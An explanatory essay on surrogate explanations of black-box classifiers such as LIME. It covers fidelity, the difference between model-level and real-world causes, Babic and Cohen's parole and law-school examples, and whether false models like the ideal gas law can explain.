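# Why an approximate explanation of a black-box model can be mistaken for the real cause of its output

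## Black-box models, surrogate explanations and two meanings of "cause"

A surrogate explanation uses a simple model to explain the outputs of a predictive model that is too complicated to follow. An analyst fits the simple model to imitate those outputs, then treats its reasons as the reasons for them. The technique goes back at least to the 1990s and is a standard tool of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. However, two models can agree on nearly every case for different reasons. When that happens, the surrogate explanation is wrong, and a person who acts on it may be relying on a pattern that only coincides with the complicated model's outputs.

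### Classifiers, and why some are opaque

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case, such as an applicant's age and income or the words of an email, and returns a category or the probability of one. The items in the description are called features. The function is learned from past cases with known answers rather than written by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the function's parameters to make the loss, a number measuring how far the outputs are from those answers, as small as it can. Often the classifier computes a probability and assigns the category if that probability is above a cut-off. In an example from Babic and Cohen's law review article *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), a model labels a person liberal if the probability it computes is above 50%.

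A model can have a small loss even if people can't understand the function it computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for a person to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, and for functions that a company keeps secret, however simple they are. An interpretable model, by contrast, is one whose workings a person can follow. Babic and Cohen give a deliberately crude example that predicts height in centimetres as 15 plus 1.1 times weight in pounds. It predicts 174.5 cm for someone who weighs 145 pounds, and anyone can see that another pound would add 1.1 cm to the prediction.

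Babic and Cohen use "explainable AI" to mean a black box with a second model attached. The black box makes the prediction, and the second model produces an explanation on request. This explanation is post hoc, meaning that it comes after training and plays no part in computing the output. Rudin thinks this arrangement is mostly unnecessary for high-stakes decisions. On structured data with meaningful features, simple models tend to predict about as well as complex ones, and Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Babic and Cohen, however, expect that interpretable models will sometimes be less accurate, for instance in medicine.

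### Surrogates and fidelity

The surrogate *h* is a second model that is simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few features. The analyst runs the black box *f* on many inputs and trains *h* on *f*'s outputs instead of the true answers. A global surrogate imitates *f* over its whole range of inputs, which suits someone deciding whether to deploy *f*. Someone reviewing a single decision can use a local surrogate, which imitates *f* only near that one input.

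The usual measure of success is fidelity, which Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define as

$$\text{fidelity}(h) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(h(x), f(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $p$ is the distribution of inputs, $\ell$ is a loss that measures how much the two outputs disagree, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $p$. The simplest loss is 1 when the outputs disagree and 0 when they agree, which makes fidelity the share of inputs on which *h* and *f* return the same category. A surrogate that differs from *f* on 100 of 1,000 loan files has a fidelity of 0.9.

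This formula does not include the true answers, so a surrogate can score well by copying the mistakes of *f*. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore treats accuracy about the world as a separate check. The formula also does not measure which features *h* uses.

### How LIME works

The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to work on any classifier that an analyst can query. Suppose *f* takes a message from an internet discussion group and returns the probability that it comes from a group on atheism rather than one on Christianity. LIME then follows five steps.

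1. It rewrites the message as a row of ones, one for each distinct word present. The classifier itself may work with something far less readable.
2. It makes a large number of variants by deleting words at random. A deleted word's 1 becomes a 0.
3. It runs *f* on every variant and records the probability.
4. It weights each variant by closeness to the original, so that a message missing two words counts for more than a message missing most of them.
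5. It fits a weighted sum of at most *K* words to the recorded probabilities.

The fitted weights are a feature attribution, a number for each word's contribution to the output. (Other attribution methods, such as those based on Shapley values from game theory, divide up the output by different rules.) In symbols, with *h* for the surrogate where the original paper has *g*, LIME returns

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{h \in H}\; \mathcal{L}(f, h, \pi_x) + \Omega(h)$$

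$$\mathcal{L}(f, h, \pi_x) = \sum_{(z, z') \in Z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - h(z')\big)^2$$

The message is $x$ and its explanation is $\xi(x)$. $H$ is the family of simple models, and "arg min" picks the member with the smallest total. $Z$ is the set of variants. Each variant has two forms, $z$, which *f* takes as input, and $z'$, the row of ones and zeros. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared disagreement between *h* and *f*, weighted by closeness to $x$. The last term, $\Omega(h)$, penalizes complexity. For text it is zero up to *K* words and infinite beyond that, so an explanation can use at most *K* words. An exact search would take too long, so LIME first picks the *K* words with Lasso, a regression method that drives most weights to zero, and then sets their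 weights by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a newsgroup classifier that was 94% accurate on held-out messages. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to religion or atheism. The accuracy figure alone would not have suggested that these words mattered. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

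The same paper acknowledges two limits. If *f* labels sepia photographs "retro", an explanation based on which patches of the picture are present cannot express that, and if *f* bends sharply even close to $x$, no weighted sum will fit. Babic and Cohen add that mathematics does not determine which family, loss, penalty or closeness measure to use, so a person has to choose them.

A surrogate can also fit well on average but poorly near the input the analyst wants to explain. Burger trained a small neural network on a synthetic problem with two features, picked 50 inputs where the network gave the two classes almost equal probability, and fitted a logistic regression to its outputs around each. The mean squared difference in probability between *h* and *f* was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the chosen input, a typical gap of about 33 percentage points. The regressions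 did not use LIME's closeness weights, and undecided inputs are hard cases, so LIME itself may well do better.

### Observing and intervening

Ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together because people buy more ice cream and swim more in hot weather. Statisticians call this confounding, an association between two things that arises because a third causes both. High sales in a given week are still a good reason to expect more drownings that week. But to learn whether ice cream itself affects drownings, a town would have to intervene, which means setting sales to a chosen level without directly changing anything else. If it gave ice cream away in cold weeks, for example, the number of drownings would stay the same.

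$P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, while $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to $x$. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) bases its account of explanation on the second quantity. It follows the philosopher James Woodward, for whom $X$ helps to explain $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the distribution of $Y$. Association can't show which variable explains the other, because it is symmetric. For example, a flagpole's height and the length of its shadow each predict the other, but only the height explains the shadow.

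### From the surrogate to the model

Suppose a seaside town has a model *f* that predicts weekly drownings. It receives temperature and ice cream sales as inputs but uses only temperature. The two inputs rise and fall together in the town's records, so a surrogate built on sales alone would closely match *f*'s predictions there. The explanation "The forecast is high because ice cream sales are high" would be false about *f*, despite the surrogate's high fidelity.

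*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which an explanation matches the black box perfectly but uses a different feature. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are perfectly correlated. The black box *f* returns 1 when $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation *h* returns 1 when $x_1 \geq 0$, so fidelity is exactly 1. If the two features instead vary independently, each positive half the time, *h* matches *f* on only half the inputs, which is no better than chance. An explanation can therefore match the black box on every input that occurs in practice and still be a different function. Rudin's claim that an explanation can never have perfect fidelity, because it would then be the original model, is right if the comparison covers every possible input.

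The result therefore depends heavily on which inputs the analyst uses to compare the two models. If two features always occur together in the recorded data, that data cannot show which one *f* uses. LIME deletes words independently, so its sample separates words that always appear together in real messages, and a surrogate that credits the wrong one has a larger loss. But *f* then has to process inputs unlike any real case. When Burger added independent random noise to five numerical features in a set of US census records, 73% of the results were physically impossible people, some with negative capital gains. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes methods that vary features independently as "true to the model but not true to the data". Methods that keep the variants realistic are true to the data but not to the model, and some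 of them credit features that *f* never uses.

The choice of sample can change the reasons an explanation gives without much changing how well it predicts the model's output. When Burger changed only how LIME drew variants for 250 people in the census data, the feature weights shifted without a comparable change in how well *h* predicted *f* on new inputs.

A more direct test is to experiment on the model. Since *f* is a computation, anyone with access to it can change one input, hold the others fixed, and compare the outputs. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines a feature as irrelevant in this sense exactly when $f(x) = f(x')$ for every pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. If some such pair gives different outputs, the feature is a model-level cause, and an explanation that names the model-level causes has causal faithfulness. In the seaside town example,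 temperature is a model-level cause, but ice cream sales are not.

### From the model to the world

A model-level cause may have no effect outside the model. Suppose a neighbouring town's *f* forecasts drownings from ice cream sales alone. Entering a higher sales figure raises the forecast but doesn't change the number of people who drown. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the ice cream example. It calls the change in the forecast a model intervention effect and keeps the term "do-intervention" for changes to the world. A world-level cause is something whose change would alter the real outcome. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant if $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x_j))$ is the same for every value $x_j$. Here $Y$ is actual drownings, so the definition doesn't involve *f*.

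*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes the two by calling the thing in the world a "variable" and the number that goes into the model a "feature". A variable can therefore affect the model's output without being one of its features. In the neighbouring town, for example, a heatwave would raise the forecast through its effect on sales, although temperature is not among the model's inputs.

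Under strict conditions the two kinds of cause coincide. Cheng and colleagues prove that a feature has a non-zero average effect on the model's output if and only if it is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that the data include every relevant variable, no input is an effect of the outcome, *f* reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, and the independences in the data match the causal structure behind them. If the neighbouring town's model had a temperature reading and were trained perfectly, sales would have no average effect on its output. But the theorem covers only direct causes. If the number of swimmers were also an input, and heat mattered only by drawing people into the water, temperature would have no average effect on the output either, although cooler weather would still save lives. Few real datasets contain every relevant variable, as the theorem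 requires.

A surrogate is fitted to a model's outputs, so it is one step further from the world than the model is. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate had an $R^2$ (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.92 against the network's outputs but 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78. So someone who wanted to learn about insurance costs from a linear model would have done better to ignore the network. The size of the drop is specific to this network. If its errors had averaged zero and been unrelated to the inputs, the best linear approximation of the network and the best linear fit to the costs would have been the same.

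People who want to act are usually asking about causes in the world. An explanation is action-guiding if a person can correctly tell from it what to change to get a different result. A lifeguard service or a loan applicant seeking recourse (steps that turn a refusal into an approval) has to change real things, and those changes may have side effects.

### Two uses of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal and comes from coincidence or confounding (Bell and Wang, 2024, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*). In discussions of explanation, "spurious" covers two different faults. It can mean a pattern that the explainer picked up but *f* does not use, like the ice cream sales in the surrogate for the temperature-based model. It can also mean a feature that *f* does use but that has no causal bearing on the real outcome, like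 the sales figure in the neighbouring town's model, or "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

When machine-learning researchers discuss spurious correlations, they mostly have the model's own features in mind, and they seldom define "spurious" causally. Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers and found very few that did. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or did harm. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, a pneumonia detector relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, a correlation that could be called spurious for all four reasons. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, starts from the statistical meaning and then formally defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. That definition fits "Posting" poorly, because the word predicted atheism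 99% of the time in the training messages. A non-causal feature can also remain useful for prediction outside the training data. For example, bright nights go with large tides because the moon's phase drives both, and Bell and Wang point out that a tide forecast based on moonlight might do reasonably well.

The explanation looks the same whether or not *f* uses the feature, but what needs fixing differs. If *f* uses it, the explanation is right and the model needs work. Otherwise the explanation is wrong, and the model may be fine. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, reports that people cannot confidently tell whether a surprising explanation comes from a faulty method or a flawed model, and that evaluators lack a known correct answer to compare it with. For a single word in a single message, it is easy to check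 by deleting the word, running *f* again and seeing whether the probability changes.

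## A parole clerk and a law school applicant: the argument that surrogates cannot tell causes from coincidences

Babic and Cohen argue that fitting a surrogate gives no information about what caused the black box's output, so the person who receives the explanation may get a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design". Their argument rests mainly on two invented cases, a parole hearing and a law school's admissions, which support different objections to surrogates.

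### The clerk's explanation

A judge denies a defendant parole one morning, and the defendant asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk doesn't know how the judge decides, so he looks for a pattern in the morning's rulings. Everyone who got parole had passed the General Educational Development test (GED), which gives Americans who left high school early an equivalent diploma. This defendant had not, so the clerk tells him that the missing GED is the reason. Babic and Cohen point out that the same search might have turned up a different pattern, such as volunteering for a city clean-up or wearing a blue T-shirt.

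They leave the judge's real method open. Suppose she grants parole whenever a prisoner's behaviour score is at least 70 out of 100 and considers nothing else. Ten hearings might then go like this:

| Hearing | Behaviour score | GED | Blue T-shirt | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | yes | yes | granted |
| 2 | 58 | no | no | denied |
| 3 | 77 | yes | yes | granted |
| 4 | 64 | no | no | denied |
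| 5 | 83 | yes | yes | granted |
| 6 | 45 | no | no | denied |
| 7 | 72 | yes | yes | granted |
| 8 | 69 | no | no | denied |
| 9 | 88 | yes | yes | granted |
| 10 | 51 | no | no | denied |

The judge corresponds to *f*, and the clerk is looking for a surrogate *h*. The rule "grant parole to prisoners with a GED" reproduces all ten rulings, so its fidelity is 1 − 0/10 = 1. The rule "grant parole to prisoners in blue T-shirts" also has a fidelity of 1. Because the two columns are identical, no calculation on these ten rows can distinguish between the rules.

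Changing one entry in a file at a time shows which features cause the judge's ruling. In hearing 4, the prisoner has a behaviour score of 64 and the judge denies parole. Adding a GED or a blue T-shirt to his file changes neither the score nor the ruling, but six more points on the score would turn the denial into a grant. Flipping the GED or the T-shirt doesn't change the ruling in any of the other nine files either. The score is therefore a model-level cause, and the GED and the T-shirt are not.

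The flips do change what the two surrogate rules predict, and their fidelity changes accordingly:

| Files compared | GED rule matches the judge | T-shirt rule matches the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The ten hearings as they happened | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The same ten with the GED entry flipped | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The same ten with the T-shirt entry flipped | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Each score with all four combinations of GED and T-shirt | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

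Each rule does no better than chance on the full set of combinations. The clerk never sees those extra files because nobody can rerun a judge the way an analyst can rerun software.

Even a clerk who found the right feature could get the threshold wrong. The rule "Grant parole at a score of 72 or more" also matches all ten rulings, but it would mislead a prisoner who scored 71.

### Why the plausible mistake is the one people act on

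Babic and Cohen say that an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish the GED story from the T-shirt story, because it lacks "a causal picture of what is happening" in the black box. People can distinguish them, but only with knowledge that comes from outside the ten files. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the judge goes by the GED, $T$ the hypothesis that she goes by T-shirts, and $D$ the morning's rulings. Bayes' rule gives

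$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid T)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(T)} = 1 \times \frac{P(G)}{P(T)}$$

Both hypotheses predict every ruling with certainty, so the middle fraction is 1. Someone who thought $G$ was a hundred times more likely than $T$ before the hearings should still think so afterwards. The preference for the GED comes entirely from prior beliefs about how judges reason.

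Those beliefs help people reject absurd errors. Anyone who hears about the T-shirt will assume it is a coincidence, and Babic and Cohen think announcing it would harm the court more than saying nothing. The GED sounds like something a parole judge would care about, so people are less likely to notice the error. The defendant may spend months studying for the test, and a public interest group that objects to the judge's decisions may waste effort attacking a reliance on the GED that doesn't exist. Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to say that he doesn't know why the judge ruled as she did, but that several grounds would support the ruling and a GED might have helped.

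Coincidences like the T-shirt are easy to find in a search through enough features. An irrelevant feature that each prisoner has with probability one half will match ten rulings with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so a clerk who checked a thousand such features could expect about one perfect match. Ten more hearings would cut each feature's chance to about one in a million. The GED may be harder to rule out, because it could be linked to good behaviour. If disciplined prisoners both keep high scores and sign up for courses, the association will recur on other mornings. In Babic and Cohen's story it eventually stops holding, because on other days the judge grants parole to many people with excellent records and no GED.

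A GED might also help a prisoner in a way the flips leave out. If studying for it raised behaviour scores by ten points, the prisoner with 64 would reach 74 and get parole. The GED would be a world-level cause of parole without being a model-level cause, and the clerk's advice would be good even though his account of the judge was false. Babic and Cohen accept that the explanation would work if a GED were known to raise the score. But the ten files would look the same whether courses improve behaviour or well-behaved prisoners are more likely to take them.

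What we believe about how judges decide is a poor guide to how software does. A classifier may really rely on a feature that seems as irrelevant as a T-shirt, as the newsgroup classifier did with the word "Posting", and a reader who dismissed that explanation as a coincidence would have been wrong.

### The invented law school

The law school example has no irrelevant features. Babic and Cohen imagine a new school, "MIT Law", that automates its admissions using only an applicant's undergraduate grade point average (GPA), which goes up to 4.0, and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score, which runs from 120 to 180. The school has records of past students and wants to admit applicants who will get good law school grades, for instance a predicted average of at least 3.7. Babic and Cohen generated 150 synthetic students. The admissible ones have an average LSAT of 168 and GPA of 3.7, the inadmissible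 ones average 162 and 3.3, and the two groups overlap.

A linear model separates the groups with a straight line and makes nine mistakes, admitting eight students it should reject and rejecting one it should admit. A small neural network separates them with a curve and makes six mistakes, four wrong admissions and two wrong rejections. A difference of three mistakes among 150 students is weak evidence that the network would do better on new applicants. Babic and Cohen drew both groups from normal distributions, and if the two distributions have the same spread and tilt, the most accurate boundary is a straight line. The network's curve would then only reflect chance patterns in the sample. This is consistent with their recommendation to use a simple model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable.

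If the school uses the linear model, it can publish the weights, and a rejected applicant can work out which combinations of grades and test scores would have got her in. The network has no short formula like this. The school could print the network's curve if there were only two inputs, and Babic and Cohen agree that this would help, but nobody can draw the boundary of a model with dozens of inputs. So the school fits a straight line to the curve around the middle of the applicant pool, at an LSAT of about 165 and a GPA of about 3.6, and offers the line as its explanation.

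The line and the curve nearly coincide in the middle of the pool, but they are far apart at an LSAT of 175, where the line puts the minimum GPA at about 3.0 and the network's minimum is about 3.4. A rejected applicant with a 175 and a GPA of 2.9 would conclude from the line that she needs another tenth of a point. If she raised her GPA to 3.1 and applied again, the school would reject her again. Applicants with a 175 and a GPA between 3.0 and 3.4 can at least tell that something is wrong, because the line puts them on the admitted side and they were rejected.

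The applicant's error is different from the clerk's. The network does use both grades and test scores, and higher grades would get her in, but she has the amount wrong.

### A line fitted where the applicant stands

LIME fits a new surrogate for each case, so a school that used it properly would not give an applicant with a 175 a line fitted at 165. A simplified boundary with the same figures shows how much this matters. Let the minimum GPA for an applicant with LSAT score $L$ be

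$$m(L) = \max\big(3.4,\; 3.6 - 0.06\,(L - 165)\big)$$

At an LSAT score of 165, the minimum GPA is 3.6. It falls by 0.06 with each extra LSAT point until it reaches 3.4, a little above 168, and then stays there. A line fitted at 165 keeps falling, and at 175 it gives 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0. A line fitted to the boundary at 175 is flat at 3.4, so it gives the applicant the correct minimum and shows her that retaking the LSAT would not help.

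Real local surrogates are not always this local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, examined how LIME handles tables of numbers. LIME draws its variants from the spread of the whole dataset, wherever the case being explained lies, and then gives the nearer ones more weight. On artificial data shaped like two crescents, LIME's lines for three widely separated points had similar slopes, although the boundary ran in a different direction near each point. Features that strongly influenced the output across the whole dataset had hidden the ones that mattered locally.

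Their alternative searches outward from the case until the black box's prediction changes, then samples around that point. For the applicant with a 175 and a 2.9, it samples around a GPA of 3.4, where the network admits some people and rejects others. Around 2.9 the network rejects everyone, so there is no boundary to fit. On a credit dataset, LIME's default settings gave an average agreement of 0.67 between the surrogate and the black box close to the case, where 1 is perfect agreement. Narrowing LIME's weights raised the average to 0.70, and sampling at the boundary raised it to 0.85. On a news dataset, the same three figures were 0.64, 0.67 and 0.79.

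A real LIME explanation could therefore mislead Babic and Cohen's applicant, mostly because of a poorly chosen sample, which an analyst can improve. It might also not give her a target to aim for. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, LIME can show how important a factor was to one decision but cannot quantify its effect precisely enough to guide what someone does next.

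### Whether different rules for different people are insincere

Babic and Cohen anticipate the point about local fitting and think it makes things worse. In their diagram, a red line approximates the network's curve near the middle of the pool. The network rejects an applicant with an LSAT of 170 whom the red line would admit, so the school needs a second, purple line to explain her rejection. But the purple line would admit some applicants with lower test scores and higher grades whom the network also rejects. Babic and Cohen say that if these applicants compare their letters, they will know the school was insincere to at least one of them.

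They compare the school to someone who ends a date by telling a man he is wonderful but claiming never to date men under six feet. A month later, he learns that this person is seeing someone who is 5′8″. The height rule fit his case, but it was not the reason he was rejected.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The person on the date stated a false rule about all men, but a line fitted at an LSAT of 175 is false about other applicants only if someone offers it as a rule for them. Under the simplified boundary, an applicant with a 165 and a GPA of 3.5 could get in by raising her GPA to 3.6 or by gaining two LSAT points, since the minimum GPA at 167 is 3.48. An applicant with a 175 and a GPA of 2.9 could not get in with any number of extra LSAT points. These two pieces of advice contradict each other as general rules, but both are correct about the same function because its boundary bends.

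The transparent rule that Babic and Cohen recommend has the same property. In one version, the school adds LSAT/100 to GPA/2 and admits everyone whose total exceeds 3.5, provided that their GPA is at least 3.7 and their LSAT score is at least 164. An applicant with a 175 and a 3.6 has a total of 3.55 and fails only on grades. An applicant with a 160 and a 3.9 has the same total and fails only on the test. The school will give each of them a reason that doesn't apply to the other, and nobody would accuse it of lying to them.

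Still, applicants who each have one line cannot see how their separate reasons fit together, as applicants with the whole published rule can. They also don't know how far from their own case the line can be trusted.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, repeat the charge with two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey, who would get different coefficients because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. They say LIME constructs a linear model that would also have denied Steve the loan, and they call the result a rationalization. They now ask institutions to justify decisions instead, with good reasons that need not be the ones that produced them. But countless lines would deny Steve the loan, and LIME has to choose the one that best matches the black box across many variants of his file. A rationalization only has to agree with the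 decision, whereas LIME's line has to match what the black box would have decided if Steve's circumstances had been different. It can do this badly, and may even get Steve's own case wrong, but it still provides evidence about the model, which the clerk never had.

Nicholson Price, reviewing the 2023 article favourably in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, makes much the same point as Rudin about imperfect fidelity when he writes that "there's a gap by definition". But there need not be a gap at a particular applicant's scores. The line fitted at an LSAT score of 165 matches the simplified boundary exactly for every score up to 168.

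Whether the school is being honest therefore depends on what it tells people. In Babic and Cohen's own story, it says that the line is "our best simplifying guess", not the actual formula. This is honest, although the school should also say where the guess stops working. It would be insincere if it presented the line as the rule it had applied.

### Stating how far an explanation reaches

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure the fault that the man discovered after his date. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. If that is a sufficient reason, other photographs with zebras should get the same label, even if their own explanations mention something else. The sufficiency of the explanation for a case $x$ is

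$$m^s(x) = P\big(f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; \text{the reason given for } x \text{ also applies to } x'\big)$$

where $x'$ is another case drawn at random from those that arise in practice. "Under six feet" has a sufficiency below 1, because it also applies to the man who is 5′8″. A companion measure, consistency, is the share of cases with the same explanation that get the same prediction.

To calculate sufficiency, an analyst has to know which other cases a reason applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues examine only consistency for LIME, because methods of this kind sometimes do not specify the region where the surrogate holds. The school's fault is more accurately described as a similar omission than as insincerity. It does not state in its letters who else they cover, so applicants who compare them have to guess.

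Some explanations state which cases they cover. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace LIME's weighted sum with an if-then rule that is meant to hold, with high probability, whatever the other features are. For the simplified law school, "if GPA is below 3.4, reject" is such a rule, and it is true of every applicant it covers. Weights are harder to apply to a new case because a feature's effect can change. The word "not", for example, may raise a film review's score in "not bad" and lower it in "not good". In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none.

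Another solution is to keep the line and state the range over which it can be used. If the school tolerated an error of 0.1 in the minimum GPA, the line fitted at 165 would be usable up to an LSAT of 170, and a note giving that limit would have protected the applicant with a 175. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, compute ranges like this for many features at once. They look for a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which the surrogate and the black box differ by less than a chosen tolerance. They might require this to hold for at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. The box can also reveal that a surrogate wrongly gives no weight to a feature the black box uses. In that case the box will be narrow in that feature's direction, because the surrogate soon fails when the feature changes.

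Havasi and colleagues prove that approximating the largest box can take on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$ evaluations of the model, where $D$ is the number of features. That is 2 for the law school and about 155 million for a model with 30 features. Their algorithm therefore finds a large box, not necessarily the largest, by building it up from boxes for smaller groups of features. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, address a similar problem using only queries to the model. They look for the largest cube centred on one person in which that person's explanation stays good enough with high probability. Everyone inside the cube can share the explanation, so a school would not have to write a different rule for each applicant.

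None of this would have stopped the clerk. That morning, "no GED" applied to five prisoners, and the judge denied parole to all five, so its sufficiency is 1. "No blue T-shirt" also scores 1. Dasgupta and colleagues emphasize that the score depends on the population. An explainer for an animal classifier might safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Likewise, the GED explanation would score lower only on a morning when prisoners without a GED had good records.

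### Several explanations that fit

Babic and Cohen also object that surrogate explanations are not unique. They give the example of a friend, Dave, who is half an hour late for a film. His partner says he could have a work emergency. This is consistent with his absence, but so are a traffic jam and a sick relative, and the person waiting needs to know which it is to decide whether to buy two tickets, change to a later showing or go in alone.

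In Dave's case the possible explanations conflict, and his partner has no evidence for the one offered. In other cases several explanations are true together. The applicant with an LSAT score of 165 and a GPA of 3.5 could correctly be told that either a slightly higher GPA or two more LSAT points would have got her in. No further fact makes one of them *the* reason. The same is true of a fully transparent linear rule, so Babic and Cohen ask for too much if they want a single actual reason for every decision.

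Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show how wide the choice of explanations can be. They ran four explanation methods on one person's income prediction from one model and got four markedly different sets of weights. They acknowledge that part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different aspects of the model. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 accurate explanations for each person, each describing a way to alter the person's file that would change the model's decision.

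Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box's decision generally has no single true explanation, and they worry about who chooses which one to give. A developer debugging a model has no motive to choose badly, but a bank that expects a rejected customer to contest its decision can pick, out of many true explanations, the one that is hardest to challenge. Bordt and colleagues advise an outside examiner who can query the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly.

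They also treat explanations' dependence on the exact shape of the model as a sign of arbitrariness. A linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions for a diabetes dataset, yet the explanations differed even for a patient on whom the two models agreed. That difference can also be read as appropriate, since two models that reach the same answer by different calculations ought to have different explanations. A method that gave both models the same explanation would repeat the clerk's mistake.

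### A reason that is not a cause

The clerk's mistake is the most serious problem Babic and Cohen raise, because an explanation can be unique and hold over a clearly stated range, yet still name something that made no difference. They give the example of two navy pilots. Goose flies behind Maverick and has to anticipate when Maverick will slow down. On one flight, Maverick slows down because of thick cloud when the distance between the planes has also grown. If he tells Goose that he slowed down because of the distance, the explanation fits everything Goose saw. But the next time they meet thick cloud, Maverick will slow down, Goose will not, and they may collide.

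The law school could make this mistake too. Suppose its files also record whether an applicant graduated with honours, the network ignores that entry, and every college awards honours at a GPA of 3.4. With the simplified boundary, the rule "admit with honours, reject without" matches the network for every recorded applicant with an LSAT above 170. The school can state that range in its letters, and applicants within it who compare letters will find no contradiction. If a college then lowers its honours requirement to 3.2, an applicant with an LSAT of 175 and a GPA of 3.2 will graduate with honours, but the network will still reject her.

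## The ideal gas law: whether a false model can still explain

The honours rule gives a false account of the network, but every surrogate is false about its black box in some respect, and so are many of the best models in science. Philosophers who defend surrogate explanations start from this fact. Their usual example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

where $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of gas in moles, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as taking up no space and never attracting one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law explains why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air.

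The van der Waals equation drops both assumptions:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other, and both predict that halving the volume will roughly double the pressure. If someone squeezes the same gas from 0.2 litres to 0.1, the ideal gas law still predicts a doubling, but the van der Waals equation predicts a rise of only about 5%. The ideal gas law's false assumptions are harmless in the large container because attraction and molecular size hardly affect the pressure there, but in the small one both affect it greatly, so the law wrongly predicts the effect of squeezing the gas.

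### The rationalization objection

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses an argument by the philosopher Will Fleisher that LIME's surrogates can explain in the way the gas law does. Fleisher calls the opposing view the rationalization objection, and sets it out in three premises:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from the black box.
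3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the black box.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. The gas law has both faults too, since it leaves out forces that help to set the pressure and its predictions are slightly off. But a student who learns it still understands gases better than before. Fleisher holds that understanding requires a person to grasp information about causal patterns, in Woodward's sense of what would change under an intervention, and be able to use it, not merely to have a feeling of insight.

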